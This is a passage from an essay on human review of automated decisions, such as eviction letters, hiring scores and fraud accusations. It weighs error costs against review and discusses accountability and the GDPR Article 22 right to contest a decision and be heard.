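The formula treats all errors as equally serious. Suppose each wrong letter from the better tool threatens eviction by mistake and does £1,000 of harm, while each of the reviewer's false corrections only makes a friendly reminder less accurate and does £50 of harm. Without review, 10 wrong letters do £10,000 of harm. With review, 4 wrong letters and about 20 false corrections do about £5,000. Review more than doubles the number of errors but halves the harm. If her false corrections were the ones that threatened eviction, review would increase the harm, so an organisation has to record what kind of mistake each override made or prevented.

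Accountability is also missing. A tenant facing eviction may reasonably want a named person to answer for the decision, even if that person makes it no more accurate. This supports routine review less than it seems to, because signing a decision doesn't make someone able to explain it. The hiring manager could not say why a red candidate was unsuitable, except that the score was red. A manager responsible for the whole system who can explain its rules might give a better answer, although he may know nothing about the particular case.

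The law also protects the right to be heard. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent to automate a decision, Article 22 entitles the person to give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The British safeguards are similar. Hearing from the person can improve accuracy. Mrs Marsh, for example, knows about her payment plan even if nobody wrote it down. But a driver accused of fraud should be able to answer the accusation even if the answer doesn't change the decision, and error rates don't measure whether he had that chance.

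An organisation with a very accurate system might therefore stop reviewing routine outputs, where the law allows it, but still have to provide a reviewer for anyone who objects. That reviewer's cases will be very different from the ones in the formula, because people who object are more likely than others to have been wronged. The error rate among their cases may be well above the break-even point even if it is 1 percent overall.
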